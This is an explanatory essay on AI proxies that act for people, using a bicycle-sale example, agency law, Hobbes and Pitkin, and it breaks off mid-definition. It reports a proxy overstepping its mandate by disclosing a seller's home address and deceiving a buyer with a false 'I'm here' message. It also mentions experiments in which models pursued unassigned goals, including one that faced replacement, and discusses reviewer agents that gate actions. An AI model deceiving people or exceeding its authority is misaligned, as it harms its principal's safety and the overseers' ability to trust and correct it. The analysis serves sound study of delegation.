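# AI proxies: overseeing and dealing with AI through an AI that acts for you

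## What an AI proxy is and why people send one

An AI proxy is an AI system that stands in for a particular person in dealings with others. It may bargain over a price, answer questions, accept or refuse an offer, or check what another AI is about to do. Lawyers, estate agents and literary agents have long done this kind of work, and much of the theory about proxies comes from studying such people. In autumn 2026, large companies began offering the service to consumers as software, and the other party is sometimes software too.

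### A bicycle for sale

Suppose Ruth wants to sell a used bicycle. She tells an AI on her phone to get the best price it can, accept nothing under $200, keep her address private until she has agreed to a pickup, and give up on Sunday night if the bike hasn't sold. Daniel has told his own AI to find him a commuter bike for at most $280. While Ruth and Daniel are busy elsewhere, the two AIs find each other, exchange forty messages about tyre wear and a scratched frame, and settle on $240.

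Ruth is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Her AI is an *AI agent*, an AI that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains that agents run on the same language models as chatbots, but in a loop. The model picks an action, such as sending a message. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. The loop can continue while Ruth isn't watching.

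Her AI is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for Ruth in dealings with somebody else. Many AI agents, such as one that sorts the files on a laptop, are not proxies, though distinguishing the two takes some care. Daniel's AI is the *counterparty*, but Daniel would be the counterparty if he had answered the advertisement himself. The *deployer* is the company that builds or runs Ruth's proxy and can shape how it behaves. The same company can be the deployer on both sides of the sale.

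The *mandate* is what Ruth has authorised. It has a goal (sell the bicycle for as much as possible), a scope (bargain and propose a pickup), limits (the $200 floor, the address) and a duration (until Sunday). Businesses write mandates too. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market in which a seller caps the discounts its agent may give, or forbids it to use certain data, while a buyer sets a spending cap or a minimum gain.

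A mandate doesn't fully determine what a proxy will do, because the proxy applies it using its own estimates of the facts. Xie shows that two proxies can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to trade. Suppose Ruth and Daniel had both told their proxies to split the gain evenly, and both proxies knew Ruth's floor of $200. Ruth's proxy guesses that the bicycle is worth $320 to Daniel, so it asks for $260. Daniel's proxy knows that he would have to replace the brakes, so it puts the value at $260 and offers $230. Both proxies follow their instructions, but Ruth and Daniel miss a sale that would have suited them both.

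Something similar to Ruth's case has already happened. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and left the sale to Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month. Within a day, Sataua reports, Muse had agreed to a deal and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. The buyer was human, so only the seller used a proxy.

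Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its mandate, since it may have relied on permission that Robb had already given. An instruction to sell a keyboard to a local buyer arguably includes telling the buyer where to collect it, though most human helpers would have checked first. The message at the door is harder to defend because it falsely stated where Robb was, and "sell my keyboard" is hard to read as permission to do that.

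### Why people hand the job over

Robb wanted to skip the haggling, and that seems to be the usual motive. Early users of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant that people reach by text message, give it errands that are more tedious than difficult. Fintech Brain Food's *You know that thing we did?* reports that in five days one user, Sheel Mohnot, had it negotiate a Comcast bill down from $100 to $60, find a podiatrist within his insurance network and fill in the forms, book an appointment at the motor vehicle office, and link two airline reservations. The newsletter's author also used it to interpret other people's WhatsApp messages, which he sometimes finds hard. These reports come from enthusiasts, and people who had bad results may be less likely to write about them.

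People send AI proxies partly to save time and partly to get better results. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises both. Its examples include "selling a car for more" and lowering a bill, and it says the agent can negotiate for its user and will keep working after the user closes the app. People who hate bargaining, or do it badly, have more to gain from this than skilled hagglers.

Some counterparties don't want to deal with AI proxies. The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If one diner's software can try for a table all night, diners who phone are at a disadvantage, and the restaurant has to handle the traffic.

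### Representing a person and reviewing other AIs

Selling the bicycle is outward work. The proxy deals with other people and their AIs, and bargains, answers or signs in Ruth's name. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, gives an example of why even answering takes judgment. He would be happy for his roommate's agent to ask his agent whether he had recently ordered dish soap, but not to ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. Both answers come from the same list of orders, so a permission to read the list can't allow one and block the other. His proxy has to judge what he would want a roommate to know.

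A proxy can also act as a *reviewer*, checking what another AI does before it takes effect. Ruth might have a second AI read each message her selling AI drafts and hold back any that contains her address. Meta runs a separate agent called Sentinel alongside Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Axios reports that Muse proposes an action and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that already authorises whatever is about to leave the user's virtual machine, so it may exercise less judgement than the word "agent" suggests.

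People review poorly when they get too many requests, which is the case for using an AI reviewer. Meta's executives told Axios that users who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets low-risk ones go ahead if the user has authorised them before. Hylak expects that agents talking to each other will produce so many permission requests that people will turn the requests off altogether. A reviewer can check hundreds of messages with the same care, but if it applies the wrong policy, it can repeat the mistake on every one. Meta's examples of sensitive actions are sending an email and making a purchase. Neither covers a Marketplace chat, which is where Robb's address was disclosed.

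Ruth exercises *direct oversight* when she personally inspects or approves the AI's actions, for example by reading each message and approving it before the AI sends it. With *indirect oversight*, she relies on a proxy to inspect, approve or deal with other AIs, and she sees only what the proxy passes on, such as that the bicycle sold for $240 and that a man is coming on Saturday.

In both jobs, the proxy keeps Ruth from seeing some of what happens. When it bargains for her, she never meets Daniel's AI and cannot tell whether it lied about the brakes. When a reviewer checks her selling AI, she sees only the messages the reviewer refers to her. She could ask for the full record, and Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. But reading forty messages about a bicycle takes about as long as writing them. Most of a proxy's convenience comes from not having to read everything,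 so a design that restored direct oversight of everything would remove much of the reason to use one.

### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who sends another to act for them faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent knows things the principal doesn't (*hidden information*), does things the principal can't see (*hidden action*), and has different aims from the principal. The trouble comes from the combination. If the proxy shared Ruth's aims and reported truthfully, its private knowledge would do her little harm, and if she could watch everything without effort, she could correct a proxy whose aims had drifted.

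*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. If the miner works hard, he makes a $2,000 find with probability 2/3 and a $500 find otherwise. If he shirks, the odds reverse. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, the owner pays as little as possible, and expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a rich find and nothing for a poor one, and the miner works hard, expected profit is 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433. The bonus brings the miner's interest closer to the owner's, even though the owner still cannot see him work.

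Their example of hidden information is the used-vehicle market. Buyers who cannot tell a good vehicle from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good vehicles withdraw and the average falls further. People choosing a proxy may face the same difficulty, because proxies that bargain well are advertised in much the same way as those that don't.

The hidden part of this carries over easily to software. Rauba and colleagues point out that whoever delegates a task to an AI agent has not read the material in its context (the text it works from). Ruth's proxy, for example, has forty messages in its context, while Ruth has only a two-line summary. Nobody can readily work out from a model's billions of parameters what it will do, and the explanation it gives for a decision may be a tidy account composed afterwards.

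Whether a proxy's aims differ from its principal's is more contentious. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models pursued goals that nobody had given them, including simulations in which a model learned that its operators were about to replace it. Such situations are unlikely to arise in a bicycle sale. Two ordinary problems seem more pressing for consumers, and neither requires the proxy to have goals of its own. The proxy may misread an instruction, as Muse perhaps did, or its deployer may have its own interest in the outcome. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in revenue.

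The remedies carry over less well. A miner works for a bonus, but it is unclear what a bonus would mean to Ruth's proxy. She could pay the deployer a commission on the sale. That would give the company a reason to build a proxy that bargains hard, but no particular reason to make it careful with her address.

*Agency loss* measures the problem as the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one she got. If Daniel would have paid $280 and Ruth's proxy settled at $240, she has lost $40, and she will probably never find out. But if Ruth had haggled in person, she might have got only $225 and lost an evening. Whether she should send a proxy depends on how it compares with her own bargaining, and a proxy with a large agency loss can still do better than she would.

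### From the digital butler to Muse

People hoped for AI proxies long before the technology existed. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) traces the idea to Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 of software agents that would act as personal assistants and learn their job from the user and from agents serving other users. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, called the idea a digital butler. In 1996 Maes and Anthony Chavez presented Kasbah, an online marketplace where a seller gave an agent a target price, a lowest price and a deadline, and the agent dealt with other people's buying agents. Ruth's sale follows the same outline, but Kasbah's agents raised or lowered their offers along a curve the user had picked and could not have discussed a scratched frame.

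*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the subject more generally. It describes the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and sorts cases by the number of each: one person and one system, one person and several systems, several people and one system, or several of both. Whoever delegates must be able to understand the system, instruct it, and keep or regain control when understanding or instruction fails. Ruth and her proxy alone are the simplest case. With Daniel and his proxy, there are two people and two systems, and nobody is in charge of the whole. Critch and Krueger thought that solving the simplest case would leave much of the problem unsolved for larger groups. The bicycle example suggests why, since each proxy could serve its principal perfectly and the two could still deadlock, or strike a deal at the expense of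 a third person.

Meta announced its consumer product, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and it soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States. On September 29, OpenAI unveiled Dots, a consumer agent tool that connects to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) sees Muse and Instinct as representing the consumer in the market, and thinks they will matter most once they deal directly with sellers' agents. Until then, they mainly give consumers a new way to reach the same shops.

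People's agents have begun to deal directly with each other on a small scale. Hylak reproduces a post from September 19 by a man who had asked his Instinct to ask his sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. A woman told hers to plan a surprise with her boyfriend's Instinct, then posted the text that his Instinct had sent him. These are users' own jokes on social media, so they show that people are trying this but are little evidence of how common it is or how well it works. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a successor to the company's marketplace experiment Project Deal, is a firmer example. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with the company's model Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to haggle with their colleagues' agents for a book they would like better.

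If the boyfriend's Instinct told him about the surprise, it was loyal to him but spoiled something he would have enjoyed. This is a small example of a larger difficulty with proxies. How well can a proxy know what its principal would want, and how much should it decide before asking? To whom should it be loyal when the deployer, the counterparty and the principal want different things? What happens, in theory and in experiments, when two proxies bargain? And if people come to see other AIs only through their own AI, how much control do they still have?

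## When a proxy is different from an ordinary agent

Ruth might have two AIs on her laptop, one selling the bicycle and one sorting her holiday photographs. Both can run on the same model, in the same loop, and nobody could tell from the software alone which of them is a proxy. The difference lies in how each AI stands to Ruth and to other people. Writers on representation, from the seventeenth century to this year, suggest six conditions that might capture it:

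1. *A principal*: the AI acts for an identifiable person.
2. *Authorisation*: that person gave it the job by some act of her own.
3. *Acting in her name*: what it does with others counts as her doing, so the results bind her.
4. *Tracking*: its conduct follows what this particular person wants.
5. *Control*: she can instruct it, correct it and take the job away.
6. *An account*: it reports back to her.

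The selling AI should meet all six conditions. The photograph sorter has a principal, a job, instructions and a report to make, but it deals with nobody else and so commits Ruth to nothing. The conditions must also exclude an AI that deals with many people without acting for any of them.

### Authors, actors and mandates

Thomas Hobbes describes representation in terms taken from the theatre in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). The Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask, and Hobbes calls a representative an *actor*. The *author* is whoever owns the actor's words and deeds, and *authority* is the right to act that the author has given the actor. An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only within the limits of the actor's commission. If the actor pretended to have authority, the agreement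 binds only the actor.

These rules contain a principal, an act of authorisation and a power to bind. They are also strict on buyers. If Ruth's proxy accepted $150 when her floor was $200, Hobbes would let her refuse the sale, because a buyer who doesn't check the proxy's authority bears the risk. Modern law protects the buyer more. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, a sale can bind Ruth if the buyer reasonably believed that her proxy had authority and his belief traces back to something she said or did.

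Hobbes has much less to say about how the actor ought to use his authority. In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—I* (1964), Pitkin calls his analysis "temptingly plausible" and "peculiarly wrong". She explains part of the problem in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II* (1964): Hobbes's representative uses his authority freely, while the person he represents answers for the results. If Ruth's proxy ignores an offer of $260 and sells to the first caller for $201, then on Hobbes's account it represents her as fully as a proxy that took the $260. Pitkin thinks that account is incomplete.

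The missing element is the represented person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats Pitkin's later book, *The Concept of Representation* (1967), as a common starting point, and quotes its central puzzle, that the represented must be "both present and not present". A representative who only repeats what people told him to say isn't really acting, but if he does whatever he likes, they aren't acting through him. Pitkin answers that he needn't respond to actual instructions, but the principal's wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Even if Ruth never mentioned payment by cheque, her proxy tracks her in this sense if a dislike of cheques would have changed what it accepted.

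The idea of control comes from agency law. Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. The principal doesn't have to exercise that control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, defines an agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control". With a few exceptions, the principal can also revoke the agent's authority even if they agreed otherwise, though the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it.

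Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, captures most of this in a single object, the mandate. At minimum, a mandate is a record that the principal creates by authorising the agent, that leads the agent to act on her behalf, and that she can revoke. An agent with a mandate is *delegated*, and one without a mandate is *autonomous*, regardless of who owns the machine or where its goals came from. A delegated agent also leaves its principal a record of what it did, but she never sees the internal state behind that record, so the two can differ.

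Reporting back has a precedent in politics. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes accountability as explaining what one did and why from accountability to somebody who can punish. An AI can produce an explanation, accurate or not, but is much harder to punish.

### What a bad proxy can lack

A lawyer who forgets her client's wishes and never returns his calls is a bad lawyer, but she is still his lawyer, because that relationship doesn't depend on how well she does the job. Tracking a principal and reporting to it are likewise matters of degree, so a proxy can track its principal poorly, or report late and vaguely, and still be a proxy.

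How well a proxy tracks Ruth is a matter of degree, but an action is either within the proxy's authority or outside it. Ferreira's formula for agency loss reflects this difference. The loss is L = V(b′) − V(b*), where b′ is the best action the mandate allows, b* is the action the proxy chose, and V is an action's value under the mandate. Settling with Daniel for less than he would have paid is a loss of this kind. Suppose the proxy had instead sold to a stranger for $290, more than Daniel's limit, by giving the stranger Ruth's address too early. The formula would not record a gain, and Ferreira would count the disclosure separately, as a violation, because it was outside the proxy's authority.

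Some representatives, though, act without authorisation from the people they represent. Hobbes lets guardians represent children, who cannot authorise anything, and derives the guardian's authority from whoever governs the child. He thought guardians could commit their wards only where a civil government gives them the power. Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, argues that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating him as one, perhaps without his knowledge. Ruth's neighbours could do this to a chatbot that happens to write like her. But an informal representative of this kind mostly influences what people believe about those he seems to speak for, whereas a proxy makes deals that somebody has to honour. If Ruth never authorised those deals, it's hard to see why she should have to honour them.

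A proxy must act in the principal's name, but only in a loose sense. The Restatement has rules for *undisclosed* principals, so Ruth may be responsible for a sale even if Daniel never learns that she exists. A reviewer signs no contracts, but when it releases a draft, the message goes out as if Ruth had approved it, which is enough to meet the requirement.

Control also seems necessary, although the law recognises some powers that the giver cannot revoke. A borrower may give a lender a *power given as security*, and statutes let shareholders make a voting proxy irrevocable. These powers protect the holder or a third person, and the Restatement distinguishes them from an agent's ordinary authority. This fits the general rule: if Ruth can't take a power back, it probably exists for someone else's benefit. A harder case is a document that keeps an agent's authority in force after the principal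 loses the capacity to decide. She can no longer instruct the agent or revoke the authority, but the agent still acts for her. It seems fairest to say that she exercised her control in advance, when she signed.

### Seven hard cases

Ferreira accepts a thermostat setting as a minimal mandate, because whoever turns the dial to 20 degrees gives the device a task, leaves a record of it and can cancel it. Many software settings don't qualify, because they only adjust a service that the designer already meant to provide. But a thermostat is not an agent. On Ferreira's account, an agent has standing aims, perceives its situation, appraises what matters in it, selects among permitted actions and revises its behaviour from feedback. A thermostat is only a "delegated system" because it appraises nothing, and it also has nobody to deal with.

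A *messenger* is a harder case because he seems to meet all six conditions. Suppose Ruth sends a boy to Daniel with a letter. He delivers her offer in her name and in her exact words, she can call him back on the way, and he'll tell her that the letter arrived. But he has nothing to decide, and Pitkin's representative has to act with some independence. So meeting the six conditions makes something a proxy only if it is already an agent. An AI messenger easily becomes one. If Ruth asks it to tell Daniel that $220 is too low, it will choose a tone, probably add a reason, and perhaps hint at a price she would accept.

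A shop's own assistant can obey a customer without being the customer's proxy. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on the legal standing of AI agents, gives the example of someone who tells Alaska Airlines' AI to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The AI searches for the flight and reports back, but the customer is still the third party, the one the agent deals with, because the airline put the AI there and has to stand by what it offers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a real case in which Air Canada was liable after its customer-service software promised a price that the airline didn't want to offer.

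Ruth and Daniel might share one AI. If it only carries proposals between them, it is a *mediator*, not a proxy, because nothing it suggests commits either of them. If both authorise it to close the sale, it acts for two principals in one transaction. The Restatement permits this if both consent, but requires the agent to tell each that it also acts for the other and to deal fairly with both. The AI can follow both their wishes when it sets the pickup day, but not when it sets the price, because every dollar Ruth gains between $200 and $280 comes from Daniel. If it picks $240 as fair, it is acting as an arbitrator whose decision both have agreed to accept.

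Ruth's proxy may also hire a *subagent*, such as another AI that arranges shipping. Under the Restatement, a subagent acts for both the principal and the agent that appointed it, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The agent needs authority to make the appointment. The shipping AI is therefore Ruth's proxy if her mandate covers hiring help, even though she has never heard of it. A tool that only calculates postage needs no mandate. Ferreira adds that the hired AI may do only what the hiring AI granted it authority to do, and that authority can never grow along a chain of agents. If Ruth's proxy may not disclose her address, it can't permit the shipping AI to disclose it, so someone has to ask her.

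Suppose an AI has Ruth's password and uses her account for a goal of its own, posting advertisements for bicycles she doesn't own to learn how much they would sell for. To a buyer it looks just like a proxy, but it has no authority from Ruth. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) explains that when a user lets an AI operate her account, the AI's authority derives from hers. It may do only what she could do by hand, it acts as her representative rather than as a new account holder, and she can end the arrangement.

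Hobbes's rule for feigned authority would make the actor alone responsible. That works fairly well when the actor is a swindler with assets. An AI owns nothing, so the buyer bears the loss unless he can recover it from the deployer or from Ruth. Ruth could sometimes *ratify* an unauthorised act, meaning that her later approval would give it the effect it would have had if she had authorised it. But there are limits on whose acts a person can ratify. In a case reported by the American Law Institute, the court held that the supposed principals could not have ratified an unlawful advertising text message because its sender did not qualify as an agent.

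The last case is a proxy whose *owner has died or forgotten it*. If Ruth dies on Friday and her proxy sells the bicycle on Saturday, the sale may well be valid. Under the Restatement, the owner's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it, and relatives are unlikely to think of notifying the proxy. If Ruth instead sells the bicycle to a neighbour and forgets about the proxy, its authority ends when it should conclude from the circumstances that she would no longer assent. Three weeks of unanswered questions might be enough. Ruth's limit of Sunday night deals with both situations more simply.

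If nobody holds a mandate any longer, the AI is autonomous under Ferreira's definition, and whoever now owns it is responsible for it. It has stopped being a proxy because of something that happened to Ruth, though the AI itself may be unchanged and still sending the same messages about the scratched frame.

### The collapse argument

Suppose Ruth is alive and well and keeps her proxy after the bicycle sale. In the first month she reads its messages. By summer she reads only the results. A year later it buys and sells household goods on its own estimate of what she needs, and she couldn't say what it did last week. There is an argument that it is no longer her proxy:

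1. A proxy differs from an ordinary agent because a person's will explains what it does.
2. As the proxy decides more and the person engages less, her will explains less.
3. Eventually her will explains only the launch.
4. So the proxy becomes an ordinary agent.

Hobbes would reject premise 1. For him a representative differs from other people in having been given a right, and it doesn't matter whose will explains the details. A crowd can even give a representative authority "without stint" and own everything he does from then on. So Ruth's authorisation would be enough to keep the AI her proxy for as long as it lasted. This view is good for deciding who has to pay for the new sofa but poor for deciding whether Ruth wanted one, and people who send a proxy presumably care about both. Pitkin's complaint against Hobbes applies fully here.

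Authorisation has more content in modern law, because it depends on what the agent believes each time he acts. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to act that way. A purchase in the twelfth month must therefore be based on what Ruth seems to want in that month. This account of authorisation avoids Pitkin's complaint, but accepting it means conceding most of premise 1, because it makes the principal's will part of what authorisation means.

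Premise 2 treats a proxy deciding more and its user's will explaining less of its conduct as a single change, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose the bicycle Ruth is selling belonged to her father. One proxy follows a rule she typed in, to accept the first offer above $200, and sells to a man who will strip the frame for parts. Another proxy knows about her father and turns the man down without asking her. The second proxy decided more and Ruth engaged less, yet her will explains its conduct better, because a proxy can follow its user's standing wishes without new instructions.

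Ferreira describes an assistant that works this way. It hears its principal agree to a colleague's request for a revised report by Friday. Without being told to, it sees that her Friday is already full, sets aside time earlier in the week, and drafts an outline from what was said at the meeting. It leaves the sending to her because her policy forbids unconfirmed messages. Her commitment to the colleague explains nearly everything the assistant does here.

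Ferreira distinguishes a *generic profile*, which holds broad assumptions about what usually matters to people, from a *personalised* one, which holds what matters to this user, and warns that the generic assumptions can override a preference that is important to her. If Ruth's proxy uses the maker's defaults where she has stated no preference, then the more it decides, the less her will explains its decisions, as premise 2 claims. Recorded wishes also become outdated. So the premise is true of some proxies and false of others, depending on how accurate their information about the user is, which has to be measured.

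Mansbridge's *gyroscopic* representation is a trickier case, in which voters choose a politician who already thinks as they do and who then follows her own convictions. Ruth might similarly choose an AI with her tastes and let it run. The voters' will explains why the politician was chosen, but perhaps nothing she does afterward. Mansbridge still counts this as legitimate representation, but she doesn't consider it a relation between a principal and an agent, because the representative doesn't answer to the voters' existing preferences. This supports about half of the collapse argument. An AI could still resemble Ruth after it stopped being answerable to her.

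Ruth can answer premise 3 by pointing to a power she hasn't used. Ferreira gives the example of a self-driving car. People call it autonomous, but if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, the car is delegated, even if she never touches the controls. The jury instruction's "right to control" has the same effect in law. An unused power can also help explain what happens. If Ruth would have stopped the AI for buying antiques, then it is still running partly because of her. Each time the spending cap she set a year ago prevents a purchase, that is also partly because of her.

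To intervene, Ruth has to find out what the AI is doing while there's still time, and her command has to take effect. A right to interrupt is of little practical use when two AIs exchange forty messages in a minute, however a jury would view that right. A thin report did little harm while Ruth was reading the messages herself, but once the report is all she sees, her ability to intervene depends on how good it is.

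Even if all three premises hold for some neglected proxy, the conclusion doesn't follow. Ferreira counts an agent as autonomous, rather than delegated, only when nobody retains authority over its goals. Ruth could give up that authority by handing the goals over for good, but she doesn't give it up by losing interest. Her neglected AI still spends her money and makes agreements that bind her, which an ordinary agent can't do. In that respect her position is worse than the argument implies, because she has a principal's liabilities and gets little of the benefit.

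The argument works better when applied to single actions. Matt Robb's wish to sell his keyboard explains why Muse agreed to a deal with a buyer, but not why Muse told the buyer that Robb was at the door. In the same conversation, a proxy can represent someone faithfully on the price and hardly at all on something they never thought about.

### Consent and the law

A more basic legal objection is that the Restatement's definition requires two people to assent, and Ruth's AI did not agree to anything. Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under the principal's control. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even as an intermediary.

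When a model writes "I agree to act for Ruth", the sentence commits nobody, although an outward sign of assent is enough for a human agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that an AI can't form agreements, hold property or lose a licence, and that programming it to act dutifully doesn't give it a legal duty. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal authorises her agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery, and he spends $150. If that exceeds his authority, he owes her the extra $50. When the agent is software, either the principal or some company has to cover the $50.

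Which company, if any, is the user's legal agent depends on the arrangement. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AIs to pitch new authors to publishers. LitAI would be the author's legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its AIs do, although providers often write liability caps and compulsory arbitration into their terms of service. But when somebody has a coding tool update her blog under her name, there is no legal agency, because she has published something with the help of software. Ruth's bicycle sale could probably be treated as either kind of case.

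Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that an AI has an identifiable principal. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent at each link, but the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all shape what the AI does. This objection seems to confuse influence with authorisation. A law school shapes a lawyer's judgement without becoming her client, and only Ruth put the bicycle up for sale. However, the company that runs Ruth's proxy can quietly give it new instructions during the sale, which a law school can't do to a graduate in the middle of a case. Cheong and colleagues have therefore found a serious threat to tracking and loyalty, even if Ruth remains the principal.

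Much of the analogy still holds. The rules on how authority begins, how far it reaches, when it ends and whether an agent may pass it on mostly depend on what the principal does and what other people can reasonably believe. They don't depend on the AI's consent, and Hobbes also derives authority from the author, the person represented. The agent's duties don't carry over to an AI, because they rely on an agent who can be sued or shamed.

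Desai and Riedl suggest using agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and letting engineers find other ways to meet it. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to guide the design and regulation of AI agents, and argues that visibility and liability will need new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl's main example is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A human agent who exceeds his authority may be held liable afterward, but an API can block the request. A few lines of ordinary code could enforce Ruth's $200 floor by blocking any lower acceptance, however persuasive the buyer has been.

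Desai and Riedl say that code of this kind is arguably stronger than a threat of damages. But it covers only what somebody thought to write down. A human agent's duty of loyalty is meant to cover what the written rules leave out. Desai and Riedl found that computer science's standard picture of an agent lacks this duty, and they want developers to train it into the models.

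## How well a proxy can know and represent its principal

Code can enforce Ruth's $200 floor because she wrote it down. She never wrote down most of what she wants from the sale, and hasn't thought about some of it, so her proxy has to infer these wishes. *Fidelity* is how closely the proxy's choices match those Ruth would make or endorse. The choices she would make can differ from those she would endorse, because people often make choices they don't endorse afterwards.

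### Four things a proxy could be faithful to

Suppose Ruth has told her proxy to take the highest offer it has by Saturday evening, and four offers arrive. A dealer offers $270 but will pay by cheque, which takes a week to clear. A commuter offers $260 in cash, and Ruth's rent is due on Monday. A student offers $215 and tells a story about a stolen bicycle. Ruth nearly always gives in to such stories and nearly always regrets it. A workshop that teaches refugees to ride offers $200. If Ruth had a quiet hour to think, she would sell to the workshop and borrow the rent from her sister.

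| What the proxy follows | Who gets the bicycle | How somebody could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's instructions | The dealer, $270 | Compare the sale with what she typed |
| The choice she would make | The student, $215 | Have her answer the same messages herself |
| Her interests | The commuter, $260 | See how she is managing a month later |
| Her view on reflection | The workshop, $200 | Give her the facts and some time, then ask |

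Instructions are easy to check, but Ruth wrote hers before she knew about the cheque. A proxy that does what it predicts she would choose will copy her weakness for sad stories, which may be one reason she sent a proxy at all. A proxy that pursues her interests needs a theory of what is good for her, which she might reject. Her reflective view seems like the best target, but it is the hardest to verify, because a proxy could defend almost any sale by claiming that Ruth would have approved of it on reflection.

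The four often agree, as they would have if the commuter had offered $280 in cash and nobody else had written. But their differences matter a lot for interpreting the experiments, most of which test whether software can predict what a person will choose or say. Those results are direct evidence about the student's row of the table and only indirect evidence about the others.

### Delegates, trustees and patients

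Political theorists have a similar dispute about whether a member of parliament should be a *delegate*, who does what the voters tell him, or a *trustee*, who uses his own judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for the trustee in 1774, in a speech to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his effort, and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to follow their opinion. One of his reasons was that instructions settle a question before the debate that is supposed to inform the decision. Six years later he withdrew from the election in Bristol because he had lost so much support there.

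Part of Burke's argument applies to Ruth's proxy, which also learns things during the sale that she didn't know when she gave her instructions. But Burke thought Parliament deliberated for the whole nation, so a member might have to vote against the wishes of his own city. Ruth's proxy serves only Ruth, so if it passes over the dealer, it needs a reason that has to do with her.

Pitkin answered this dispute in *The Concept of Representation* by arguing that a representative should act in people's interests without being persistently at odds with their wishes. A representative who departs from their wishes must explain to them why those wishes conflict with their interests. On this view, the proxy might sell to the commuter for $260, provided it tells Ruth about the cheque, but it would need good reasons to make a habit of this.

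Doctors and judges face this problem when a patient can't decide for herself. Under *substituted judgement*, a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. Under the *best interests* standard, the surrogate decides what would be best for her. American surrogates usually start with any instructions the patient left, then turn to substituted judgement, and fall back on best interests if nobody knows enough about her. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the test but requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, which brings the two standards closer in practice.

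Relatives aren't very good at substituted judgement. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

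So a proxy that sometimes guesses wrong about Ruth makes the same kind of mistake as husbands and daughters who act as surrogates for patients. But they have to guess because the patient can't answer. Ruth's proxy could avoid a wrong guess about the cheque by asking her.

### Replacing one voice in a group

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when replacing a person with software makes no difference, then tests it on written debates.

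In their model, each participant i has a *type* θᵢ, which stands for her preferences among the possible outcomes. The state x of the discussion is everything that has happened so far. Her *policy* πᵢ describes what she would say in any situation. In state x, she makes remark u with probability πᵢ(u | x). A *mechanism* τ takes the state and everyone's remarks and produces the next state. The last state is the outcome ω, and participant i's payoff is gᵢ(ω, θᵢ).

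In their debates, three to five people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether the country should adopt a universal basic income. The mechanism was a language model that acted as mediator and drafted a consensus statement from the opinions. Each person critiqued the draft without seeing what the others had written, and the mediator then revised it. The revised statement was the outcome, and a person's payoff was how strongly she agreed with it.

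Now suppose a substitute policy π̃ replaces the real one, π*. Jarrett and colleagues define three ways in which the two could be equivalent:

- *Cloning*: π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every remark and every state.
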